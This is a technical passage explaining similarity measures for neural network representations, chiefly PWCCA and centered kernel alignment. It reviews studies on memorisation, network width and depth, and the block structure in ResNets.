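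PWCCA is therefore close to linear regression, but it gives more weight to directions that account for little variance and, unlike regression, is not invariant to rotation. It's hard to see what the absolute values add. Regression is also asymmetric, but its score is easy to interpret.

### Generalising and memorising networks

Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to compare networks that generalise with networks that can only memorise. They trained five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with the same set of shuffled labels. Shuffled labels have no systematic relation to the images, so a network can only learn them by memorising each image. All ten networks reached almost zero training error. For each layer, the researchers averaged every filter's output over all positions in the image and compared the networks in pairs.

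In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar, probably because they need features such as edge detectors whatever the labels are. In later layers, the generalising networks were much more similar to each other than the memorising networks were. Surprisingly, two memorising networks were no more similar to each other than to a generalising network, even though they had learned identical labels. At the output, the networks within each group were very similar on the training images, but on new images only the generalising networks were still similar.

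Plain CCA and SVCCA gave broadly the same results as PWCCA, so the main result doesn't depend on PWCCA's odd weights. PWCCA differed in some details, such as showing that the generalising networks became more similar again in the last two layers.

Google Research's *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?* (2018) suggests that there are many ways to memorise a dataset but fewer ways to learn something that generalises. This is plausible, but part of the gap in scores may come from how many directions each kind of network uses. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as more of their filters were switched off. They expected this because they thought memorising uses more of a network's capacity. If memorising networks do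 spread their activity over more directions, PWCCA includes more weakly matched directions in its average, which lowers the score.

The finding that memorising networks are no more similar to each other than to generalising ones could also be evidence against PWCCA. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, includes a test with a similar design. It assumes that networks trained with the same proportion of shuffled labels should be more similar than networks trained with different proportions, and it rates a measure lower if its scores don't show this. Whether the 2018 result reveals something about memorisation or a weakness of PWCCA depends on whether that assumption is right, which can't be determined from the similarity scores alone.

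### Wider networks and the correlation of −0.96

The next experiment tested whether wider networks end up more alike. One motivation was the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, which holds that large networks train well because they are more likely to contain a small subnetwork with lucky starting weights. If so, separately trained large networks might tend to converge on the same subnetwork. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five networks at 13 widths, from a quarter to seven times the standard number of filters per layer.

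Wider networks were more similar to each other. The average CCA distance fell from about 0.47 in the narrowest group to 0.28 in the widest. In untrained networks, the distance fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63, so most of the effect comes from training.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that for a fixed number of inputs, raw similarity scores rise with width even when two representations are unrelated. PWCCA was among the measures they tested. But this effect is unlikely to explain the 2018 result, because Morcos and colleagues compared 128 randomly chosen filters from the final layer at every width. They point out that this sampling should, if anything, make wide networks look less similar, because it leaves out more of each layer. Kornblith and colleagues, using CKA, also found greater similarity in wider networks.

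Networks that were more similar to each other were also more accurate on new images, with a correlation of −0.96 between CCA distance and test accuracy across pairs of networks. Morcos and colleagues had computed the distances on training images, so they suggested that CCA distance might predict test accuracy without a separate validation set.

The correlation between CCA distance and accuracy could be due to network width, which varied across the experiment. Wider networks were both more accurate and more similar, and any two quantities that change steadily with width will be strongly correlated, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Within this family of networks, CCA distance does indicate accuracy when the widths are unknown, but anyone who trained the networks knows the widths and could probably predict accuracy about as well from those. The figure doesn't show whether, among networks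 of the same width, the more similar ones are more accurate.

The ten networks in the comparison of generalising and memorising networks all had the same width, and the ones that generalised were more similar to each other. This is some evidence that similarity can predict generalisation when width is fixed. But the memorising networks can't generalise at all, and a practitioner would want to predict much smaller differences in accuracy. A proper test would fix the width and vary something else, such as the learning rate or the amount of training data. Even if that test succeeded, the method would require training several copies of each network, which is often harder than setting aside some validation images.

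### Two hundred networks in five clusters

Morcos and colleagues also compared 200 networks that Morcos, Barrett and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10. All had the same architecture and width and differed only in their starting weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step. The researchers who trained them had varied the learning rate to get networks that generalised to different degrees.

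The networks fell into five clusters based on the PWCCA distances between their eighth layers. The clusters corresponded to the learning rates, and one was very different from the other four. All the networks had similar training loss, and many had similar test accuracy, so many of these differences would not have been visible from loss and accuracy alone.

The clusters also matched almost perfectly with groups in the earlier study's plot of generalisation error against robustness to ablation (the switching-off of filters described above). This is encouraging for PWCCA, because ablation measures the effect on a network's behaviour without comparing its activations with another network's.

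The clustering is weaker evidence that training leads to a few distinct kinds of solution. The researchers deliberately varied only the learning rate, and any measurement that depends strongly on learning rate would sort the networks into the same groups. The gaps between clusters might simply reflect gaps between the learning rates they tried. If so, testing more closely spaced learning rates would fill them in.

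## Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. It computes the cosine of the angle between the layers' Gram matrices, which are tables of inner products between every pair of inputs. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues introduced it as a way to compare neural networks, after concluding that CCA is insensitive to important differences between layers.

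### The argument against linear invariance

CCA ignores all invertible linear transformations of a representation. Kornblith and colleagues objected on practical grounds that a measure with this property can't tell very wide layers apart, and they proved it. Let X and Y be two representations of the same n inputs, each with p neurons, of which n are linearly independent (so p is at least n). Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for any such measure s and any third representation Z.

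The proof relies on an invertible transformation that turns X into Y. X has n independent rows of length p. Adding p − n more rows, so that all p are independent, gives a square invertible matrix X′. Doing the same with Y gives Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible because both its factors are, and X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation are XA = Y, so Y is an invertible linear transformation of X, and the measure has to give both the same score. Centring lowers the threshold by one, because n centred inputs span at most n − 1 dimensions.

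The 65,536-column convolutional layer described earlier is wide enough for the theorem to apply on CIFAR-10. If enough of its columns are independent, a measure that is invariant to invertible linear transformations gives the layer the same score before and after training. Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural that a measure could need more examples than the network was trained on. The theorem can fail to apply to SVCCA, but only because discarding components breaks the invariance.

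Toy pair A illustrates their other objection, that training depends on the scale of directions. Suppose gradient descent fits a linear readout to one of its layers by minimising squared error. At each step, the error along a direction with variance λ is multiplied by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, the error along the direction with variance 100 disappears in one step, while 37% of the error along the direction with variance 1 remains after 100 steps. A readout on layer X would learn to separate animals from vehicles almost at once and day from night slowly, and a readout on layer Y would do the opposite. If training stopped early, the two readouts would differ even though the layers have the same span.

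When a network has more weights than it needs to fit its data, the solution it reaches can depend on scale even without early stopping. Rotations, by contrast, don't affect gradient descent in the linear case. If a network's starting weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, a fixed rotation of the activations also leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues therefore wanted a similarity measure that is invariant to orthogonal transformations but not to all invertible linear transformations. As evidence that distances between activations are meaningful, they point to style transfer, which uses a network's activations to repaint a photograph in the style of a painting.

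### The argument for it

Raghu and colleagues make the opposing case that the next layer can undo any invertible linear transformation. Given activations X, the next layer computes σ(XW + b), where W holds its weights, b its constants and σ is the nonlinear function. If an invertible matrix A transforms X into XA, changing W to A⁻¹W keeps the product equal to XW, so every later activation is the same.

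*Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that linear CKA can be low even when two representations support the same function, because the score depends on each feature's scale and how many times it is duplicated. For example, we could replace the second neuron in the four-image layer X with five copies of itself, each with a fifth of the original outgoing weight. The next layer would receive the same sums, but the CKA between the old and new versions of X is only 0.83.

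Two sets of weights can define the same network function but have different CKA scores. Many networks use ReLU, a nonlinear function that only replaces negative values with zero. In these networks, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten multiplies its activation by ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten cancels the effect. The earlier reply that training might never produce the transformed layer therefore doesn't work for separate rescalings of neurons in ReLU networks. Klabunde and colleagues list a variant of CKA that is invariant to the linear transformations compatible with ReLU.

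The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Linear invariance is appropriate for studying what a later layer could extract from a representation if its weights were free to adapt, but it is a poor choice for studying which inputs a layer places close together or what a new readout would learn first. The theorem is a problem even for the first kind of question, because with too few inputs a linearly invariant measure gives the same value for every wide layer.

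### Building the score

CKA starts by centring the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. This means subtracting from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adding back the mean of the whole matrix. In the Gram matrix of the four-image layer, the entry for cat and lorry is 16 before centring. The cat's row has a mean of 34, the lorry's column has a mean of 10, and the whole matrix has a mean of 20, so the centred entry is 16 − 34 − 10 + 20 = −8. Centring the neurons gave the same value earlier. For linear CKA, one can centre either the neurons or the Gram matrices.

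Centring can change the score substantially. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, defined the centred score to choose a kernel (a function that assigns a similarity to any two inputs) by how well it agrees with the labels. They give an example in which all inputs with one label are at one point and all inputs with the other label are at another, so the inputs determine the labels perfectly. The score without centring is 0.71 when the two classes are equally common, whereas the centred score is 1 whatever the proportions. They also tested how the score correlated with a kernel's accuracy on five real datasets. On one, the correlation was −0.45 without centring and 0.95 with it, but on the other four both versions correlated strongly with accuracy.

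The third step is to multiply the two centred tables entry by entry, add up the products and divide by (n − 1)². The result is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) proposed it as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. For the four-image layers X and Y from the section on CCA, the products add up to 160, so HSIC is 160/9, or about 17.8.

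That number is hard to interpret because doubling all of X's activations would quadruple it. The last step removes the dependence on scale:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

The factors of (n − 1)² cancel. For the four-image layers, the result is 160 / (√416 × √128), or 0.69, well below CCA's 0.95. X has five-sixths of its variance along one direction, while Y's variance is spread evenly over two. This difference does not affect CCA.

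If each centred table is written as one long list of numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so it can't exceed 1. A score of exactly 1 means that one table is a multiple of the other, and the two sets of points therefore coincide after a rotation or reflection and a uniform rescaling, as *Optimal Transportation and Alignment Between Gaussian Measures* (2025) explains. CKA is a similarity, but its arccosine, the angle, can serve as a distance, and *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) discusses it in that form.

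### Why comparing inputs amounts to comparing neurons

The first section stated without proof that multiplying two Gram matrices entry by entry and adding everything up gives the sum of squared inner products between the neurons of X and those of Y. The proof only requires changing the order of a sum. Write xᵢₐ for the activation of neuron a of X on input i, and yᵢᵦ for the activation of neuron β of Y. The entries of the Gram matrices for inputs i and j are

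Kᵢⱼ = Σₐ xᵢₐxⱼₐ and Lᵢⱼ = Σᵦ yᵢᵦyⱼᵦ

Multiply them and add up over all pairs of inputs. For each pair of neurons a and β, the terms are xᵢₐyᵢᵦ × xⱼₐyⱼᵦ. The first factor contains only i and the second only j, so the double sum splits into a product of two identical sums:

Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ = Σₐᵦ (Σᵢ xᵢₐyᵢᵦ) × (Σⱼ xⱼₐyⱼᵦ) = Σₐᵦ (Σᵢ xᵢₐyᵢᵦ)²

When the neurons are centred, each inner sum is n − 1 times the covariance between neuron a and neuron β. Linear HSIC divides by (n − 1)², so it equals the sum of the squared covariances over all pairs of neurons, one from each layer. HSIC and CKA can't be negative because a sum of squares can't be.

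The identity also saves computation. With 10,000 inputs, a Gram matrix has 100 million entries, but the matrix of covariances between two layers of 512 neurons has about 262,000. When there are more neurons than inputs, the Gram matrices are smaller.

### The same number in statistics and neuroscience

Linear CKA has the same formula as the RV coefficient, which statisticians had already used for decades. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, trace the RV coefficient to work by Yves Escoufier in the early 1970s. Ecologists and food scientists are among its main users. A typical use is to check whether wines that taste similar are also chemically similar. Josse and Holmes complain that machine-learning researchers working on HSIC seem to have overlooked the RV coefficient.

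When each layer has only one neuron, CKA equals the square of the ordinary correlation, so a CKA of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. Comparing a CKA score directly with a mean canonical correlation is therefore misleading, even apart from any difference in weighting.

Neuroscientists use a close relative of CKA called representational similarity analysis (RSA). They often need to compare a brain region with a computer model, but have no way to pair measurement channels with artificial neurons. RSA instead compares the relations among stimuli, an idea that Muttenthaler and colleagues trace to psychology research from 1970. Researchers compute the dissimilarity between the responses to every pair of stimuli, compare the resulting table with one from a model, and then test statistically which of several models fits best (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020, *Comparing representational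 geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*).

RSA has many versions, depending on how researchers measure dissimilarity and compare the tables. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, showed that the version that uses squared Euclidean distances, centres the tables and compares them by their cosine is exactly linear CKA. The squared distance between inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. The first term is constant along each row and the second along each column, so centring removes both. This leaves the centred Gram matrix multiplied by −2, a factor that cancels in the cosine.

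RSA usually omits the centring, which can make unrelated responses look similar. Suppose one neuron responds to three stimuli with 1, 0 and −1, and another responds with 1, −2 and 1. The two are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. The squared distances between responses are 1, 4 and 1 for the first neuron and 9, 0 and 9 for the second, so the uncentred score, which is the cosine between these two lists, is 1/3. Williams notes that this score cannot fall below 1/3 for any three points in a plane.

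The entries of a distance table aren't independent, because two distances that share a stimulus also share its measurement noise. Diedrichsen and colleagues showed that correcting the cosine between two distance tables for this dependence also gives linear CKA. Other common forms of RSA, such as those that compare only the ranks of the distances, are not equivalent to linear CKA.

### Linear and RBF kernels

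Replacing the inner product with another kernel gives a nonlinear version of CKA. Kornblith and colleagues tested the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly it falls. They set it to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so that rescaling the whole layer has no effect.

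At a bandwidth of 0.8 times the median, two inputs at the median distance have a similarity of 0.46. At 0.2 times the median, their similarity is about four millionths, so only close neighbours contribute much. Gröger and colleagues therefore describe small-bandwidth CKA as a measure of local, nonlinear structure. The bandwidth is too small if every input resembles only itself, because the Gram matrix of any layer then becomes the identity matrix and all pairs of layers score 1.

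RBF CKA approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth σ grows, because the exponential is then approximately 1 − ‖x − x′‖²/2σ², and centring a matrix of squared distances gives the linear Gram matrix. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments and used the linear one by default. The comparisons below also use linear CKA unless they mention RBF.

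### CKA as CCA weighted by variance

Writing both measures in terms of principal components shows how they differ. Let uᵢ be the pattern of responses along the i-th principal component of X, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the variance of that component. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. The centred Gram matrix of X is, up to a constant, the sum of the tables uᵢuᵢᵀ, each multiplied by λᵢ. Multiplying uᵢuᵢᵀ by vⱼvⱼᵀ entry by entry and adding up gives ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩², the squared correlation between the two components. Therefore

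mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p₁

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² × √Σⱼμⱼ²)

where p₁ is the number of neurons in the narrower layer. Both formulas add up the same squared correlations between components. CCA gives all of them equal weight, while CKA multiplies each by the variances of the two components.

In pair A, the animal–vehicle pattern has variance 100 in one layer and 1 in the other, and the day–night pattern has the reverse. Each pattern contributes 100 × 1 to the numerator, for a total of 200. The denominator is 100² + 1², or 10,001, so the score is 0.02. In pair B, the shared direction contributes 100 × 100 to the numerator and the nine small directions contribute nothing. The denominator is 100² + 9, so the score is 0.999.

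| Measure | Weight of pair B's large direction, relative to a small one | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| SVCCA (99% of variance) | 1, with one small direction dropped | 0 | 0.11 |
| PWCCA (neurons along the axes) | 10 | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| Linear regression | 100 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Linear CKA | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.999 |

When a direction has high variance in both layers, CKA in effect weights it by the square of that variance. A direction with ten times the variance of another in both layers therefore counts a hundred times as much.

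Each extreme score is defensible. CCA gives pair A a score of 1 because a later layer could extract the same information from either layer, and CKA gives it 0.02 because the two layers arrange the photographs very differently.

For pair B, CKA is 0.999 because both layers have the same dominant division, between animals and vehicles, which accounts for most of the differences in distance. CCA is 0.1 because nine of the ten distinctions available to a later layer have no counterpart in the other network. These smaller distinctions also affect distances. If all the animals have about the same value on the large direction, the small directions determine which animal lies closest to a given cat, and the nearest neighbors could be completely different in the two layers. Whether a network uses these small directions has to be tested separately.

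Kornblith and colleagues show that a regularised form of CCA, the canonical ridge, gives measures between CCA and CKA. It weights a component with variance λ by λ/(λ + κ), where κ is a constant chosen by the researcher. With κ = 0, every component has weight 1, as in CCA. As κ grows, the weights become proportional to the variances, and with suitable normalisation the score approaches CKA. For pair A, the normalised score is 1 at κ = 0, 0.80 at κ = 1 and 0.20 at κ = 10, with κ in the same units as the variances.

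Kornblith and colleagues decided against this method for exploratory work because choosing κ takes a lot of effort and makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous. That is a reasonable practical objection, but CKA still relies on a choice of κ, which it fixes at infinity, just as CCA fixes it at zero.

### Can the measures find the matching layer?

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple test for choosing between the measures. If two networks have the same architecture but were trained from different starting weights, each layer in one should score as most similar to the layer at the same position in the other. They ran the test on ten 10-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They left out the logits, so there were nine candidate layers and random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

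They repeated the test with ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. The Transformer is the architecture behind current language models. Each encoder alternated between self-attention sublayers, which combine information from different words, and feed-forward sublayers, which process each word separately. There were 12 sublayers, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time. They recorded the activations at four points within each sublayer.

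| Measure | CIFAR-10 networks: correct matches (%) | Transformers: range over the four points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, mean square | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean square | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 80.6 | 70.5–76.5 |
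| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 | 99.3 | 80.8–95.8 |

On the CIFAR-10 networks, CKA almost always found the right layer, while PWCCA did no better than guessing and SVCCA did at best slightly better. Changing SVCCA's threshold didn't help. Linear HSIC, which is CKA without the final normalisation, found the right layer only 22.2% of the time, so the normalisation is essential.

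The Transformer results make it doubtful that these results are decisive evidence against linear invariance. On the Transformers, all the measures did far better than guessing, and mean squared CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. If CCA failed on the CIFAR-10 networks because it disregards variance, it should have done badly on the Transformers as well.

Layer width is a more likely explanation. The Transformer sublayers all have the same width, and Kornblith and colleagues compared them on 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than the number of neurons. Layers in the CIFAR-10 networks range from 16,384 columns at the start, if every position counts as a neuron, to 64 in the pooling layer near the end. CCA averages over the narrower layer's directions, and a layer with thousands of columns can predict 64 directions well almost regardless of what it represents. The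 pooling layer would then be the best match for many layers, which would also explain how the mean CCA score could do much worse than guessing.

CKA still has a practical advantage, since it worked on layers of very different widths without adjustment. Results from the Transformers also gave some direct evidence that scale carries information. One operation in each sublayer multiplies every channel by its own learned constant. After this step, CKA showed a checkerboard pattern that distinguished the two kinds of sublayer, and the pattern was consistent across networks. CCA can't detect this effect because its scores are the same before and after the step.

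### Does the test assume its own answer?

The test counts a measure as correct when it matches layers by position. This assumes that separately trained networks do similar things at similar depths. If they didn't, even a perfect measure would fail the test. So choosing CKA because it gives such networks high similarity scores, and then citing those scores as evidence that the networks are similar, risks circular reasoning.

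Part of the result isn't circular, however. The calculation doesn't use a layer's position, so CKA could match 99.3% of layers correctly only if each layer's Gram matrix had distinctive structure that recurred across networks. The measures that failed on the same networks missed this regularity.

The source of this regularity is less clear. Each position in these networks has a characteristic image resolution and receptive field size, which might be enough to identify some layers even if the networks had learned different features. Kornblith and colleagues found that trained networks were much more similar to each other than to untrained ones, so training does affect the score. Running the matching test between pairs of untrained networks would be a more direct check, because any success would have to come from the architecture.

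Failed matches are also hard to interpret. In Transformers, when the measures were applied after each sublayer's output is added to its input, linear CKA found the right match only 73.6% of the time, compared with 95.2% for mean squared CCA. CKA could be the worse measure there, or it could be confusing neighbouring sublayers because they really are similar, since adding the input back tends to keep them alike.

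The test depends only on which layer gets the highest CKA score. Squaring every score, so that 0.9 became 0.81 and 0.5 became 0.25, would leave the 99.3% accuracy unchanged. The test therefore supports using CKA to rank layers by similarity, but it doesn't show how similar two layers with a score of 0.9 are.

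## How depth and width change the representations of image networks

The depth of a neural network is its number of layers, and its width is the number of neurons in each layer, or of channels in a convolutional layer. Engineers often make image networks more accurate by increasing one or both. Since 2019, researchers have used CKA to study how the extra layers and channels change the networks' representations.

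### Reading a CKA heatmap

A CKA heatmap shows the similarity between every pair of layers in a network. Both axes list the layers from input to output, and the colour of each cell gives the score for one pair. The diagonal compares each layer with itself, so every score on it is 1, and the halves on either side are mirror images.

If each layer changes the representation a little, the scores fall gradually with distance from the diagonal. A bright square on the diagonal means a run of consecutive layers have similar representations, and a sharp edge means the representation changes abruptly there. A heatmap can also compare two networks, with one on each axis. The diagonal scores need not be high in that case, so a bright diagonal is evidence that the networks go through similar stages in the same order.

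Comparing the layers of a residual network (ResNet) with CKA produces a checkerboard pattern. Each residual unit, a group of a few convolutional layers, adds its result to its input. In an invented network with one neuron per layer, CKA is just the squared correlation. Suppose the input has variance 4, and each of two units adds a result with variance 1 that is uncorrelated with everything before it.

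| | Input | Inside unit 1 | After unit 1 | Inside unit 2 | After unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Inside unit 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.17 |
| After unit 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Inside unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |
| After unit 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1 |

Kornblith and colleagues found that similarity scores alternated between high and low across the layers of a 62-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and they attributed this pattern to the architecture. The representations after each residual addition are similar because they all contain the original input, which the activations inside a residual unit don't. When they plotted the two kinds of layer separately, layers that worked at the same image resolution were more similar than layers at different resolutions.

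### When extra layers stop helping

Kornblith and colleagues also used heatmaps to find out what happens when a network is too deep. They started with a ten-layer convolutional network without residual connections and repeated its layers two, four or eight times.

| Repetition of layers | Depth | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10 | 93.9 |
| 2× | 18 | 94.8 |
| 4× | 34 | 93.7 |
| 8× | 66 | 91.3 |

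In the 66-layer network, more than half the layers were very similar to the last one. These layers could still have done something useful despite their high CKA scores, by refining directions with little variance. To check, Kornblith and colleagues trained a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on each layer's activations. Probe accuracy rose progressively with depth in the shallower networks, but in the 66-layer network it stopped rising less than halfway through.

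The probes therefore agree with the heatmap, at least for the ten classes the network was trained on. The problem seems to come from the difficulty of training very deep networks without shortcuts, since the 62-layer ResNet didn't have it.

CKA also matched layers between networks of different depths, with or without residual connections. Kornblith and colleagues describe the new layers in a deeper network as effectively inserted between the old ones. So a deeper network goes through similar stages in smaller steps, rather than repeating the shallow network and then continuing from where it ended.

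### Wider networks become more alike

In another experiment, Kornblith and colleagues varied the width of a ten-layer convolutional network and trained copies from different starting weights. As the width increased, the copies became more similar to each other and to the widest network, with scores approaching 1. Morcos and colleagues had already used PWCCA to show that wider networks were more similar to each other.

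The early layers approached the maximum score at smaller widths than the later ones, possibly because early layers detect a small set of general features that even a fairly narrow layer can represent. Kornblith and colleagues found some support for this when they compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The early layers were similar across the two datasets, but the later layers were not.

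Some of the increase with width could be due to chance. Gröger and colleagues estimate that the CKA score of unrelated representations grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons divided by the number of inputs. But their calculation assumes that variance is spread evenly over all the neurons. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) instead relates the chance score to a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions with a substantial share of the variance. In a trained layer, the effective dimension can be much smaller than the number of neurons.

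*From Plato to Aristotle* tested the effect of width on comparisons between vision models and BLOOMZ, a family of language models of different sizes. It reduced every representation to 128 principal components and subtracted the chance score. The strength of the trend towards higher similarity in larger models stayed the same at middle depth and fell only from 0.92 to 0.85 at the last layer. Width alone therefore doesn't necessarily produce a large spurious trend, but this result doesn't show how large the chance score was in the 2019 experiment.

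### The block structure

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet for *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, the largest early study of depth and width. Their CIFAR networks have three stages, each working at a different image resolution, and the number of channels doubles from one stage to the next. They made the networks deeper by adding layers to every stage and wider by multiplying the number of channels. ResNet-14 (10×), for example, has 14 layers and ten times the standard number of channels.

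| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14 (1×) | 92.0 | 67.8 |
| ResNet-14 (10×) | 96.0 | 80.2 |
| ResNet-38 (1×) | 93.8 | 72.3 |
| ResNet-38 (10×) | 95.7 | 80.5 |
| ResNet-164 (1×) | 94.4 | 73.9 |

Widening raised accuracy more than deepening did, but the comparison isn't fair. A convolution connects every input channel to every output channel, so a network with ten times as many channels has about a hundred times as many weights.

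Nguyen and colleagues trained ten copies of each CIFAR network from different starting weights. They computed CKA on the test images, in small batches to save memory, and plotted the results as heatmaps. They included every intermediate step, such as normalisation and the addition at the end of each residual unit, so the heatmaps have far more rows than the networks' stated number of layers.

Small networks showed only the checkerboard. As the networks became deeper or wider, a large bright square appeared, usually in the last two stages. Nguyen and colleagues named this the block structure. It means that CKA scores a long run of consecutive layers as nearly identical. Its size and position varied between copies of a network, but every copy of the deep and wide architectures they checked had it. It also appeared in wide networks without residual connections, so it doesn't require them.

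Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether the block structure depends on a network's absolute size or on its size relative to the training data. They kept the architecture fixed and trained on smaller and smaller subsets of CIFAR-10, keeping the classes balanced. With less data, narrower and shallower networks also developed the block structure. The result was the same on CIFAR-100.

This is good evidence that relative size matters, because the architecture didn't change. Task difficulty seems to matter as well as the number of images. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. On the full CIFAR-100 dataset, the block structure appeared only in deeper networks, apparently because a harder task uses more of a network's capacity.

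### One dominant component

Inside the block structure, one principal component accounts for a large fraction of each layer's variance. Because of CKA's weighting, that component can determine almost the whole score, as it did in toy pair B.

A component less dominant than the one in that example can still make CKA high. Suppose the first component of each of two layers has 60% of the variance and another 40 components have 1% each. If the layers share only the first component, CKA is 0.6² / (0.6² + 40 × 0.01²), or about 0.99.

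Nguyen and colleagues found three pieces of evidence for this in real networks. The layers with a dominant first component were those in the block. A heatmap of the squared cosine between the layers' first components looked much like the CKA heatmap. When they removed the first component from every layer, the block structure almost disappeared. In networks without a block structure, the first component accounted for much less of the variance, and removing it left the heatmap mostly unchanged.

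The layers in the block therefore pass on one large component, but each still computes a nonlinear function. Nguyen and colleagues found that ReLU activations were zero about as often inside the block as outside it. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith traced the dominant component to a small group of images with a shared feature such as background colour.

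### Deleting layers from the block

Linear probes in the 2020 study gave a similar result to that from the 66-layer network. Probe accuracy rose throughout networks without a block structure, but in networks with one, it improved little from the start of the block to its end. Probes placed before and after the residual additions showed that the shortcuts are important for preserving the representation through the block.

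Nguyen and colleagues then deleted residual units one at a time, working backwards from the end of each stage. They kept the shortcuts, so the signal could bypass each deleted unit. Deleting units from the middle stage had little effect on test accuracy in networks with a block structure, but reduced it more in networks without one. The size of the drop also seemed to depend on how large and clear the block was in each copy.

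Deletion is a stronger test than a probe because it measures the whole network's accuracy after the change. The result suggests that many units in the block are redundant. Nguyen and colleagues propose using the block structure to find layers that could be removed to compress a network.

### Why wide networks can look both alike and unique

Nguyen and colleagues next compared separately trained networks. Layers from different copies of ResNet-38 (1×), which has no block structure, were about as similar to each other as layers within one copy. Between networks of different shapes but similar accuracy, each layer was most similar to layers at the same proportional depth in the other network.

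In wide or deep networks with a block structure, layers outside the block were somewhat similar across copies, but layers inside the block were highly dissimilar from those in any other copy. This dissimilarity seems to contradict the finding that wider networks become more alike.

Kornblith and colleagues varied the width of a network with eight convolutional layers and no residual connections, while Nguyen and colleagues used ResNets with at least 14 layers. The lack of residual connections can't fully explain the different results, since the block structure also appeared in networks without them. More likely, Kornblith's networks were too small relative to their task to develop the block structure, so increasing their width only made their shared features more consistent.

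Later work with much more data fits this explanation. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-5m, which has about five million images, and used each image only once. They scaled the starting weights and learning rates so that networks of any width would learn features. CKA with the widest network rose steadily as width increased, with no sign that the representations of the widest networks diverged.

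When Vyas and colleagues instead trained repeatedly on 200,000 of these images, performance on the training set no longer converged as the networks became wider, although performance on new images still did. This is only indirect support, because it concerns errors rather than representations. They also averaged some of their Gram matrices over different starting weights, which would hide any component unique to one copy.

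The rest of the apparent conflict comes from how CKA weights components. In the earlier example, each layer has one component with 60% of the variance and 40 with 1% each. If two networks have different first components but share all the others, the numerator of CKA is 40 × 0.01², or 0.004, and CKA falls to 0.01. The mean canonical correlation would be 40/41, or 0.98.

A low score between two blocks therefore shows that their dominant components differ, but it gives almost no information about whether their other components match. So two wide networks can be alike even if their blocks are unique.

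### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Nguyen and colleagues also studied how the predictions of deep and wide networks differ. On CIFAR-10, they trained 200 copies of a deep network, ResNet-62 (1×), and 200 of a wide one, ResNet-14 (2×). Their average accuracies were 94.09% and 94.08%. For each test image, they calculated the fraction of 100 deep networks and the fraction of 100 wide networks that classified it correctly.

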